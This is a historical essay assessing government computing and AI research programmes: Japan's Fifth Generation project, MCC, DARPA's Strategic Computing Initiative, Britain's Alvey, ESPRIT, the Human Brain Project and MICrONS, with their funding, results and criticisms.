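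The project may also have drawn effort away from more promising methods. It was supposed to define the computers of the 1990s, but it left out neural networks, the approach that later succeeded. A panel of American experts who reviewed ICOT's work up to 1987 warned about this omission and the neglect of other lines of AI research. Japanese companies were studying some of these methods in their own laboratories, so the country did not rely entirely on logic.

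ICOT succeeded more clearly in training and connecting people. Bibel estimated that hundreds of young Japanese researchers had learned the latest methods through ICOT and its links with companies and universities. Stevens asked whether the project had made Japan more visible in computer science and answered "ABSOLUTELY YES". Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that lending researchers to a temporary institute worked well in Japan, where researchers rarely changed employers, and helped spread knowledge. But they doubted that ICOT could be a model for later projects. Warren saw a drawback in the arrangement, since ICOT could not choose most of its staff and lost them after three years.

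### Was commercial success ever the aim?

Some defenders of the project reject economic measures of its success altogether. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that making Japanese industry more competitive was "never the goal". They say the government funded basic research to benefit the international community, and that the project achieved its purpose. They also credit it with starting research that continued without government money.

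A good deal of evidence supports this. MITI's plan included no commercial product, and the ministry published ICOT's results and eventually gave the software away. Japanese companies also refused to contribute, which they probably would not have done if they had expected a profitable product soon.

But the planners did hope that industry would benefit. According to passages of the Japanese plan printed in English in Creative Computing (1984), the project would foster creative technology for Japan's own computer industry and give the country "bargaining power". The planners also promised computers that would serve the main applications of the 1990s, which implied that somebody would eventually buy them. MITI probably did not expect ICOT itself to sell anything, but commercial benefit seems to have been part of the original case for the project.

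Stevens thought that much of the argument came from confusing basic research with advanced development. A development project fails if it yields no product, but a negative result in basic research is still a finding. ICOT had learned at modest cost that specialised machines for logic gave no lasting advantage. MITI's 1981 announcement encouraged people to expect a product, although ICOT's work was mostly research.

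### The alarm in America

Feigenbaum had done much to raise those expectations long before he evaluated the project. He was a leading developer of expert systems at Stanford, and the Japanese planners had consulted him. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that he gave an invited speech at the 1981 Tokyo conference, praising the project and calling for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

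In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which carried the warning to a wider public. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a nation's wealth than material resources. Japan had few natural resources, they wrote, so it had to dominate computing and build an industry around knowledge. If it succeeded, it would become the world's leading industrial power, and the United States would be left as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted the United States to respond with a large, concentrated project of its own, which they compared to the space shuttle programme and called essential to national defence.

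Garvey, a historian, believes that Feigenbaum saw the Japanese project as a way to revive American funding for AI. His evidence includes a 2007 interview in which Feigenbaum recalled how interested the military, industry and government had been in Japan's rise. Feigenbaum may plausibly have wanted the funding, but he could also have sincerely believed his warning that Japan would overtake the United States.

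Other AI researchers objected at the time. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT pointed out that Simon and Newell had claimed in 1958 to be close to what the Japanese now promised. John McCarthy, who worked on giving computers common sense, had visited ICOT and found that nobody there was working on that problem. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he correctly predicted that ICOT would succeed in building parallel machines for logic, which he considered straightforward engineering. He was also right to be much more doubtful about intelligent processing of knowledge, because it depended on discoveries that nobody could schedule.

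McCarthy also opposed an American copy of the project. He argued that Apollo's managers could plan all the way to the landing because they needed no new science, so they could push ahead with everything in the plan and cut everything else. Doing the same in AI would be "disastrous", he said, because nobody could tell in advance which research would matter. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money, and recalled that in 1960 the government had turned down the approach behind modern integrated circuits. McCarthy had built his career on this kind of funding and so had an interest in defending it, but his argument does not depend on that.

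### MCC, the American companies' response

The most direct business response was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Several American computer and chip makers agreed to form it in late 1982 under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had directed the National Security Agency. Its members later included Motorola, Hewlett-Packard, Boeing and Lockheed. Cusumano's list of shareholders does not include IBM.

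MCC's member companies paid for it, and for many years it took no government money, so it was not a national AI programme. It was larger than ICOT. In 1989 it had about 400 staff and a budget of $70 million a year, while the Japanese project spent an average of about $40 million a year. AI was only part of MCC's work. Three of its four research areas were software, chip design and chip packaging, and the fourth, advanced computer architectures, included an AI laboratory.

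The US government contributed mainly by changing the law. In 1984, Congress relaxed antitrust rules that had discouraged competitors from doing research together. Ray attributes this change to pressure from companies that wanted to collaborate, and notes that joint projects with federal funding followed.

MCC soon had problems similar to ICOT's. Its members disagreed about what to study, and each could license only the results of the work it had paid for, which made it harder for researchers in neighbouring fields to share their findings. The companies did not always send their best people, so MCC hired its own staff. By 1988 only about 30% of its researchers came from member firms, and it had to keep persuading those firms that its work was worth paying for. It eventually produced 14 spin-off companies, but its board voted to close it in 2000.

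### Did Japan's project cause the programmes abroad?

Bibel called MCC, Britain's Alvey programme, the European Community's ESPRIT and two research institutes in Europe a "direct consequence" of the Fifth Generation project. This view was common at the time. A 1987 guest editorial in the *ICL Technical Journal*, published by a British computer company, described the 1981 announcement as the "trigger" for a rush of programmes in Europe and the United States. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed it.

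The evidence that the Fifth Generation project influenced research abroad is strongest for two institutes. Bull, ICL and Siemens founded the European Computer-Industry Research Centre (ECRC) in Munich, and Sweden set up the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS). Warren describes both as counterparts of ICOT, the Japanese project's research institute, with very similar research directions. Gallaire, who directed ECRC in its early years, agreed that ECRC and ICOT had much in common. It is unlikely that both ECRC and SICS would have put so much into logic programming at that time without the Japanese example.

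Warren put MCC and Alvey in a different group, as reactions to a perceived threat. The American companies agreed to form MCC about a year after the Tokyo conference but before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out, so MCC could have been a response to the announcement but not to the book. Garvey wrongly presents MCC as a response that came within months after the book.

Western governments and companies also had reasons to act before they heard of the Fifth Generation. Ray dates their alarm about Japanese technology policy to the late 1970s, when Japan was drawing level with the United States in some kinds of hardware and chips. Many people credited this to research projects MITI had organised among competing firms. Governments were also coming to see information technology as a source of jobs and as necessary for defence. *Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), written by Canadian officials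 after a visit to Japan, predicted that all industrial economies would increasingly depend on information technology.

McCarthy noted that the announcement was well timed. Western countries were in recession, productivity had stagnated and Japan had taken the lead in making cars. AI was getting renewed publicity because expert systems had begun to earn money. He thought the West was "ready for another bout of viewing with alarm", and that computer scientists were using the occasion to spur on their colleagues and governments.

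"Direct consequence" is therefore too strong a description of most of the programmes. Japan's announcement gave people who already wanted more public spending on computing a rival to point to and a reason to act quickly, and it probably affected when they got the money and how much of it went to AI. It also made joint research between competitors fashionable. But Ray writes that governments used the project as a justification for intervening more, which suggests that many were already inclined to. The American Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA launched in 1983, also drew on a defence research budget that had paid for AI for 20 years.

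These countries set out to copy a method with a weaker record than they supposed. MITI's joint projects had helped Japanese firms in hardware and chips, but Cusumano describes most of its earlier software projects as embarrassing failures. In one, from 1966 to 1972, the government spent ¥2 billion and recruited 200 engineers to create a common programming language for three manufacturers' computers. The project failed completely, partly because two of the companies decided to make their machines compatible with IBM's instead.

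## What did the American Strategic Computing Initiative achieve?

The Strategic Computing Initiative was an American programme to develop machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA ran it from 1983 to 1993 and spent just over $1 billion on it, on top of the agency's usual budget for computer research. The programme never produced the general machine intelligence it had promised, but it gave the US Navy useful planning software and helped to develop parallel computers and better speech recognition.

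*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a detailed history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the research, but its contracting agents wanted the right to reject the manuscript, while Duke University, which employed the two historians, insisted that they report whatever they found. A new head of DARPA's computing office later decided to cancel the history project because he thought a favourable account would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use a critical one against the agency.

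The historians never saw all the files they asked for, though they found little sign that anyone was hiding anything. They got better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former DARPA employees. Their book is therefore independent of DARPA, but it relies heavily on what the participants kept and were willing to discuss.

### How DARPA sold the programme

Robert Kahn, the director of DARPA's computing office, drafted the first proposal in September 1982. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university researchers with good ideas they couldn't fund. He asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. Most of it would go to what he called the technology base, the general methods and equipment that later products could use.

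DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, liked the idea but doubted Congress would pay for it in that form. He wanted to promise specific military products by specific dates, so that politicians could see what they were buying and check on progress. Kahn replied that nobody could schedule discoveries. He compared Cooper's demand to asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find in the American West before they set out to explore it. Like John McCarthy, Kahn thought Apollo was the wrong model for this kind of research.

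Cooper got his way. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan around three applications, one each for the Army, Air Force and Navy. Kahn then asked experts across the field to forecast what they could do in five or ten years with enough money. DARPA turned their answers into timetables running to 1993.

Cooper also used Japan's Fifth Generation project to argue for funding. He and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind the Americans and on the wrong path. But Congress was worried about Japan, and Cooper later admitted that he had used this argument "unabashedly" in private meetings with members of Congress. A senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee urged DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year. President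 Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983.

A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the initiative's applications in 1984, but two of its members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented. Brooks had led the development of software for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett ran MITRE, a defence research company. Both thought AI was less ready than DARPA claimed. Brooks feared that a generation of the best young scientists would waste its time on "unripe real problems".

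### A plan shaped like a pyramid

DARPA drew the programme as a pyramid with five main layers. From the bottom up, they were:

1. infrastructure, such as networks, research computers and a service for making chips
2. microelectronics, meaning faster and tougher chips
3. architectures, meaning new designs for computers, many of them parallel
4. AI functions, namely vision, speech, natural language and expert systems
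5. the three military applications

Above the applications, at the very top, the drawing showed Kahn's own goal, a broad base of machine intelligence technology.

The plan also contained a chart with dates and milestones, which suited Cooper. Roland and Shiman argue that the two drawings were incompatible. Kahn expected better chips to lead to better computers, then better AI and eventually new applications. Cooper expected the applications to come first and determine what researchers in the lower layers should work on.

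In either version, success at the top depended on success in every layer below. A vehicle needed much better vision software to drive cross-country at speed. DARPA estimated that this software would need a computer at least 250 times as fast as those of 1983, yet small enough to fit on board. Building such a computer required new architectures and chips. One draft of the plan said that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs".

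Such a plan is fragile. Suppose that each of the four lower layers has a 70% chance of being ready on time, and that a delay in one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all four will be ready is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If any layer is late, the people building the application must either wait or make do with existing technology.

DARPA made the problem worse by starting work on all the layers at about the same time. The aerospace company Martin Marietta received the contract for the Army's vehicle in August 1984. Most of the researchers developing new vision software for it signed their contracts during 1985, and three groups signed only in 1986. By then, Martin Marietta had already given its first demonstration, using off-the-shelf parts.

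The programme also lacked steady leadership. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left in 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts during the programme to impose a management scheme.

### The three applications

| | Autonomous Land Vehicle | Pilot's Associate | Naval battle management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Army | Air Force | Navy |
| Task in the 1983 plan | Drive 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Advise a pilot on the aircraft's systems, navigation and tactics during flight | Estimate enemy strength, compare ways to attack and draft a plan |
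| User's involvement | Little | Helped to plan and manage the work | Helped to pay for the software and tested it at fleet headquarters |
| Outcome | Cancelled in 1988 | Never entered service | Partly in use by 1987 |

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was a large fibreglass box on eight wheels, with a video camera and later a laser scanner at the front. Its software looked for the edges of the road in the camera image, calculated a line down the middle and steered along it. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered about a kilometre of paved road in just under 18 minutes. It steered by sight for 870 metres and relied on stored data for the rest.

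In the summer of 1987, the Autonomous Land Vehicle became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country on a route planned by its own software. By November it could average 14 km/h on a road and steer around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h. This was real progress, but still far short of the programme's goal of travelling 50 km across country at 60 km/h.

Computer vision turned out to be much harder than DARPA had expected. Shadows, the low autumn sun and dirt on the tarmac all confused the software. The engineers found that no single method of following a road worked everywhere. One assumed the ground was flat, and another coped with hills but failed on curves. The schedule had been optimistic from the start. Clint Kelly, who ran the project at DARPA, had asked vision researchers what they could achieve and, in his words, "sort of added twenty percent". When they protested, he settled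 for somewhat less.

The demonstrations then pulled the work away from research. Kelly invited the press to see the vehicle, which became the public face of Strategic Computing, so a visible failure could have hurt the whole programme. DARPA also added demonstrations, the first six months before the original start date. Martin Marietta's engineers responded by choosing safe, existing components and writing software just good enough to pass the next test. Because the targets rewarded speed, the engineers neglected problems that are best studied with a slow vehicle.

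The vehicle was also supposed to be a test bed for university researchers, but its engineers had little time to help them. In the two months before one demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests of their own. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in 1987 that much of the company's effort went into "shopping" for existing techniques that it could combine for a demonstration.

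Cooper had hoped the applications would draw new technology out of the laboratories, but Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled it. DARPA dropped the milestones at the end of 1987 and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. The Army did not fight to save it. One officer had complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

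Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built its own vehicle, Navlab, from a Chevrolet van. DARPA paid for it so that researchers could try risky ideas without an audience. In early tests Navlab moved at ten centimetres per second. Its successor, built with money from a later DARPA programme, reached 62 miles per hour on the highway. It did so with the help of neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely discounted. By 1995 the university had five Navlabs, and it later competed in DARPA's Grand Challenges.

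### The Pilot's Associate and battle management

The Pilot's Associate combined five expert systems, which dealt with mission planning, the state of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell Aircraft. The companies also contributed because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

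Lockheed demonstrated its version in a simulator in March 1988. The software diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot how to evade an attack. But it took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight. This was not behind schedule, according to a history of the three applications from the Good Science Project, a science-policy organisation, because the planners were counting on faster computers.

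The Pilot's Associate was too slow, and its five expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed tried to prevent these conflicts by having the software infer what the pilot wanted to do. The software also couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict where the aircraft would end up after them. By about 1991 it was clear that the Pilot's Associate would not enter service. The Air Force managers Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza wrote that year that their design had often needed "nonexistent technology".

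The Navy's project went much better. In 1986 DARPA and the Navy completed a test centre near the operations room at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor. The centre received the same live data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Naval officers tried each version of the system and told the developers what to change.

The Navy was to get five expert systems at Pearl Harbor. The first monitored the readiness of the fleet's ships and helped staff decide which ones to send on a mission. By 1987 it could do certain tasks in 90 minutes that had previously taken the staff about 15 hours. Work on the second system began only in August 1987, and on the other three in 1988 or later.

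The developers installed a separate system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986. The Navy found it promising, although it was too slow to keep up with events. Many of its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearance, so they had to build it with invented data and wait for the Navy to test it with real data.

Battle management probably succeeded because it depended least on breakthroughs. The software at Pearl Harbor worked with written records and did not have to interpret camera images. Fleet planners, unlike combat pilots, could also wait an hour for an answer. The expert systems of the mid-1980s were already fairly good at this kind of planning, and the Navy knew what it wanted from them.

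### The cuts to AI

Strategic Computing was short of money well before DARPA turned away from AI. The Reagan administration requested $142 million for it in 1986, but federal deficit-reduction efforts left only about $104 million. Tight budgets delayed the purchase of new parallel computers, and some of the applications never received the expected machines.

In the autumn of 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took charge of DARPA's computing office. Schwartz thought a funding agency should behave like a surfer waiting for a good wave, and that Strategic Computing was more like a swimmer struggling against the current. He did not think AI was impossible, but he believed the field lacked both the necessary computing power and some fundamental ideas, and that a crash programme could not supply the ideas.

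The Strategic Computing Initiative's work on speech recognition and language understanding was on course to meet or exceed the targets set in 1983, but its work on vision and expert systems was well behind. By the end of the programme, computers could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. DARPA had also wanted a general-purpose expert system that users could adapt to any subject by adding the relevant knowledge. It hired two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop one, but neither succeeded. Developers still had to build much of each expert system for its particular task.

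Under Schwartz, the office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He cut expert systems especially hard but gave more money to speech recognition and started a programme on neural networks. These choices look better today than they did to many AI researchers at the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon recalled that when they showed him three years of measured progress, he replied that he saw no new ideas.

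Strategic Computing's total budget peaked at $132 million in 1988. But Schwartz's main interest was parallel computing, and his colleague Stephen Squires wanted to build a machine that could perform a trillion operations per second. DARPA joined other agencies in a national initiative for high-performance computing, which Congress put into law in December 1991. The initiative concentrated on large scientific calculations.

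DARPA gradually stopped using the name Strategic Computing, and the programme ended on 30 June 1993. Roland and Shiman write that only the accountants noticed, and that DARPA's directors never mention it when they list the agency's successes for Congress.

### What lasted

Strategic Computing helped to sustain MOSIS, a chip-making service at the University of Southern California that was among the most useful services the programme supported. Researchers submitted their designs electronically and got working chips back, so university researchers and students could test their ideas without access to a chip factory. DARPA had approved MOSIS in 1979, before Strategic Computing began, so the programme does not deserve credit for creating it.

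The programme played a larger part in developing parallel computers. Its best-known product was the Connection Machine, which divided a problem among up to 65,536 simple processors and was built by the start-up Thinking Machines. By 1988 the second model could sustain between two and ten billion calculations per second on large problems. The machine helped convince sceptics that such designs could work, although most software was hard to adapt to them.

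Few private customers bought these machines. *Computer technology* (2003), John Alic's review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 90% of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. In 1993 Congress's auditors criticised DARPA for spending too much on hardware and too little on software, and for neglecting the rivals of Thinking Machines and Intel. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

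The effect on later AI systems is harder to trace. Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, write that the Autonomous Land Vehicle and the Pilot's Associate "did not succeed". In their view, the two projects prepared the way for decades of research in which specialists worked separately on vision, language, planning and other abilities. DARPA tried again to combine these abilities in the 2000s, when it could draw on researchers its earlier programmes had helped train. In 1988, it had estimated that Strategic Computing had already contributed to about 100 doctorates in computer science.

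### Did DART pay for all of DARPA's AI research?

American forces used DART, a program for planning military transport, during the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to" have contributed enough to the war to justify everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing, but they give no source or figures. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* reports a stronger claim by DARPA, that DART more than repaid the agency's 30-year investment in AI.

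The claim therefore comes from the agency that made the investment. The version in Roland and Shiman's book is at least conceivable, because at the rates of the late 1980s DARPA would have spent a few hundred million dollars on AI over the decade, much less than the $1 billion cost of the whole programme. But confirming even this version would require an estimate of how much more the deployment would have cost with the older planning methods, and neither book contains one. It is reasonable to believe that DART was useful in the war, but there is no good public evidence that it repaid either sum.

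### Was the programme a failure?

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed in its main aim because its parts were never integrated. Speech recognition and parallel computers improved a great deal, but vision and general-purpose expert systems did not, and DARPA's plan for machine intelligence required all of them. The historians think events supported Kahn's expectation that research would reveal which applications were possible. They describe the programme as "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base", and believe DARPA probably spent this money more effectively than most government research programmes do.

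In his Issues in Science and Technology review, Alic agrees that it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, because it had too many aims for any simple measure of success. He also criticises Roland and Shiman's book for not comparing Strategic Computing with what DARPA and other agencies spent on similar work before and after it. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the progress in speech recognition or parallel computing would have happened anyway.

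Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review after every research programme of this size. It never asked for one of Strategic Computing.

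## What did Britain's and Europe's large programmes achieve?

Britain's Alvey Programme and the European Community's ESPRIT programme paid companies and universities to do computing research together in the 1980s. Both strengthened cooperation between researchers, but there is little evidence that either achieved its main purpose of making the computer industry more competitive. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union supported from 2013 to 2023, produced detailed brain maps and widely used research software, but not the simulation of a human brain that its founder had promised.

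### How the Alvey Programme worked

The British government announced the Alvey Programme in April 1983, and its projects ran from 1984 to 1990. Japan's Fifth Generation announcement had alarmed British computer companies, and a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a response. It chose four fields:

- chips with very large numbers of circuits
- software engineering, meaning better methods for writing large programs
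- "intelligent knowledge based systems", which covered expert systems and related AI
- the interface between people and computers, including speech and image recognition

The government's statement in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, put the cost at about £350 million over five years. Companies would do £300 million of the research and universities £50 million. The government would pay half of the companies' costs and all of the universities', or about £200 million in total. The committee had wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but ministers refused because they feared that companies risking only a tenth would do research for its own sake.

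To get most of this money, companies and university departments had to propose joint projects. Partners had to share know-how and results with each other, and companies also had to license results to others in the programme on reasonable terms. Officials called the research "pre-competitive", meaning far enough from a finished product for rival companies to cooperate on it. Alvey started more than 300 projects, almost 200 of which combined industrial and academic teams, according to Cunningham and Gök's *The Impact of Policies to Support Collaboration*.

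A small directorate in the Department of Industry ran the programme under Brian Oakley, formerly the senior official at Britain's science research council. Many of his staff came from industry. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with 61 people, argues that their presence gave companies too much influence. Because Alvey's committee had not stated clear objectives, large firms could steer the work towards their short-term interests in defence and telecommunications. One software company's spokesman described the support for specialised chips as "the electronics mafia ripping off the public purse", but a senior government technologist rejected this charge.

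Oakley also bought a new and untried computer in bulk for the programme's researchers only because a British company, GEC, made it. He later called this an expensive mistake. *The Alvey Programme* (Ostler, 1990), a review of Oakley's book about Alvey, points out that Oakley gave no estimate of the money or working time wasted.

### What Alvey's evaluators found

Unlike Strategic Computing, Alvey had a formal outside evaluation, which began while the projects were still running. According to Cunningham and Gök's summary of the final 1991 report, the evaluators thought the programme had been worth its cost for the great majority of academic teams and about three-quarters of industrial ones. They also thought it had strengthened British research in important fields, and that academics had managed to continue basic research despite the emphasis on applications.

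Companies gained a good deal from working with academics, but academics learned less from companies, and companies shared little know-how with each other. For some small firms and small projects, the cost of organising the collaboration exceeded the benefit.

On competitiveness, Alvey's evaluators concluded that pre-competitive research was a "necessary but insufficient" way to improve a whole industry's performance. They had not set out to measure the programme's economic effects, so this was a judgement about how industries grow. But people who had worked on these programmes also saw few commercial benefits. Ostler, who had been an official for two years in the directorate that followed Alvey, wrote that the publicly intended results "have not materialized". He said that Britain had less of an advanced chip industry than when the programme began, and that companies still lacked software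 methods they could readily adopt, but he credited Alvey with "a respectable body of research work".

Alvey's director, Oakley, largely agreed. He wrote in *Look Back in Alvey* that the programme had trained skilled people and brought new techniques into industry but had not yet led to many successful products. He blamed the wider economy, especially the high interest rates that discouraged British companies from investing. As director, he had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but it is plausible, because a company with an invention still needs capital to manufacture and sell it, and Alvey did not provide that.

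### Why Britain did not renew it

In November 1986, a committee led by the industrialist Austin Bide proposed a five-year successor to Alvey. The government took more than a year to respond. Keliher attributes the delay to the approaching general election, a dispute over the European research budget and slow work in the trade department, which by September 1987 had still not sent the Treasury a proposal.

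Uncertainty about the government's plans did some damage. In August 1987 GEC abandoned several of its Alvey chip projects, including one worth £8.6 million, and said it did not know what the government would do next. The evaluators warned that research teams were already breaking up.

The Conservative government had always been an unlikely sponsor, since Margaret Thatcher had come to power promising to interfere less in industry. In January 1988 it decided that companies should pay for research close to commercial use, according to an answer by the minister John Butcher (Hansard, 1988). That April, Butcher accepted that Alvey had no direct successor. He pointed instead to about £84 million over five years for work that followed up parts of it (Hansard, 1988). This was less than half of Alvey's public budget. He expected European programmes to support much of the remaining collaboration.

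Timothy Walker, who ran the smaller programme that followed, defended this decision. He said that if Alvey had broken down the barriers between companies and universities, the job was done, and if it had not, trying again would not help. Ostler thought this approach was badly suited to research. The government had created a community of researchers and then withdrawn most of its support, which made their future less certain. Walker's argument depends on cooperation continuing without the money that had started it.

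### ESPRIT

ESPRIT began with the large manufacturers. According to a Hansard debate (1985), Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, invited 12 of them in 1980 to discuss joint research. Together they probably accounted for more than 70% of Europe's computing industry. European firms had about 10% of world information technology sales and only 40% of sales in their own market. After a pilot phase of 38 projects, the member states approved the first five years of ESPRIT in February 1984.

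The Community contributed 750 million ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), and participants paid about the same amount. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* explains that each project needed at least two independent companies from different member states. The research covered chips, software, office systems, automated manufacturing and "advanced information processing". Research in this last area, the closest to AI, aimed to prepare industry for computers that processed knowledge.

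By late 1985 the Commission had chosen 201 projects from 830 proposals. They involved 263 companies, 104 universities and 81 research institutes. If these 448 organisations had shared the Community's whole contribution equally, each would have received about 1.7 million ECU over five years. The money could pay for meetings, standards and many modest research projects, but it was small compared with the research budgets of the largest electronics companies. Ringrose (1994), in *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, puts the whole ten-year programme at 4.7 billion ECU.

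Early reviewers were pleased with the cooperation within ESPRIT. An independent board reported in October 1985 that it was well satisfied with the programme's progress, although it thought ESPRIT should copy Alvey's greater flexibility and better communication between participants. ESPRIT had also begun potentially important work on standards for connecting different makers' computers.

Later reviewers were more critical of the commercial results. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the Community's spending, found that ESPRIT worked too slowly to make industry more competitive, Tech Monitor reported. The auditors found some remarkable successes, but in many projects the participants had given too little thought to turning the research into products. In the 1990s the Commission shifted the programme away from helping suppliers develop technology and towards projects that included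 the companies that would use it, according to CORDIS's *ESPRIT programme*.

A House of Lords committee had given another reason for doubt in 1985. European companies still faced different national standards, border delays and restrictions on selling services abroad, while their American and Japanese rivals had large home markets. The committee thought ESPRIT could reach its full potential only if governments removed these barriers. If that was right, better research management would have helped but could not alone have made European firms competitive.

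### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project had a much more ambitious goal. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said that within a decade it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of its cells. The simulation would run on a supercomputer and calculate how signals pass through the connections between individual neurons. The original grant proposal was more cautious, promising computing tools for brain research that would "ultimately" help to emulate the brain's abilities, without saying when.

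The European Commission selected the project in 2013 as one of its first two "flagships", along with research on the material graphene. Markram and his colleagues expected €1 billion over ten years. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, which first appeared in *Nature*, reports that the project eventually received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The Commission's final assessment, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), describes the whole €607 million as EU funding.

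Many neuroscientists thought Markram's promise was unrealistic, and the disagreement became public within a year. In 2014 the three-person executive committee, which included Markram, cut a large part of the research on how the brain perceives, remembers and thinks, and a network of 18 laboratories left. That July, more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter criticising the project's management and scientific direction. They asked for an independent review and an outside steering committee. Several hundred scientists eventually signed the letter.

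The project's directors agreed to mediation with a committee of 27 specialists. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the executive committee with a larger body. About a year and a half after the project had started, the mediators recommended that it return to cognitive research, concentrate on fewer activities and adopt "concrete and achievable" long-term objectives.

From then on, the scientists put more effort into shared tools. They developed EBRAINS, an online collection of brain data, models and software with access to supercomputers. It had about 8,500 returning users when the project ended in September 2023. Other results included:

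- a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, which helped researchers identify six regions that nobody had described before
- a map of part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections
- personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery, which French hospitals tested in a trial with 356 patients
- two experimental computers that imitate aspects of how neurons communicate

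Nobody simulated the whole human brain, which has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 17,000 times as many as the map of the hippocampus. The experimental computers may eventually save energy, but today's leading AI models run on more conventional chips.

Pipa and colleagues call the project's results impressive and EBRAINS potentially transformative. They mostly judge the project by a later aim, building digital infrastructure for neuroscience, and by that standard it did well. It exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. But these targets measure use of the tools, not whether scientists understand the brain better. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part in the project, told *Nature* that he did not see the brain, only "bits of the brain".

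EBRAINS has outlasted the project that created it. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it running, but then reopened the competition and awarded that sum for the period to 2026.

### MICrONS

The American MICrONS programme studied a much smaller piece of brain. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2016 and spent about $100 million on it. The agency hoped to learn how brain circuits process information and to use the same principles in machine learning.

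Researchers recorded the activity of neurons in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. A team at the Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the tissue into thousands of thin slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. Scientists used these images to reconstruct the cells and the connections between them. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* reports about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, the largest wiring diagram of a mammalian brain so far. The biologist Francis Crick had called this task impossible in 1979 (Zimmer, 2025).

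MICrONS has had little visible influence on AI methods. The main results appeared in April 2025, eight years after Google researchers designed the transformer, and the leading AI models do not use algorithms derived from the mouse's brain. The programme's former manager, quoted by the Allen Institute, described the achievement as a platform for studying how the structure of neural circuits relates to their function. Researchers may still find useful principles in the data, but so far the programme has contributed much more to neuroscience than to AI.

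### Were the goals specific enough to fail?

| Programme | Goal | Could outsiders recognise failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Alvey | Help British companies sell competitive computing products | Not clearly, since the government set no target for sales or market share |
| ESPRIT | Give European industry the technology to compete in the 1990s | Not clearly, for the same reason |
| Human Brain Project | Simulate a human brain within ten years, in Markram's version | Yes, but the grant proposal set no date for this |
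| MICrONS | Map a cubic millimetre of brain and use the findings to improve AI | Yes for the map, but much less so for AI |

Alvey's planners had a chance to set a commercial test. John Alvey later recalled spending about an hour of his committee's first meeting arguing that it should begin with the market and make something like a business case. He gave up, and the committee planned around technologies instead. When the British chip industry shrank, critics could point to the decline, but supporters could reply that it would have shrunk further without the programme. ESPRIT could have used Europe's 40% share of its own market as a baseline, but ESPRIT was so small compared with the industry that a change in that share would have been weak evidence of the programme's effect.

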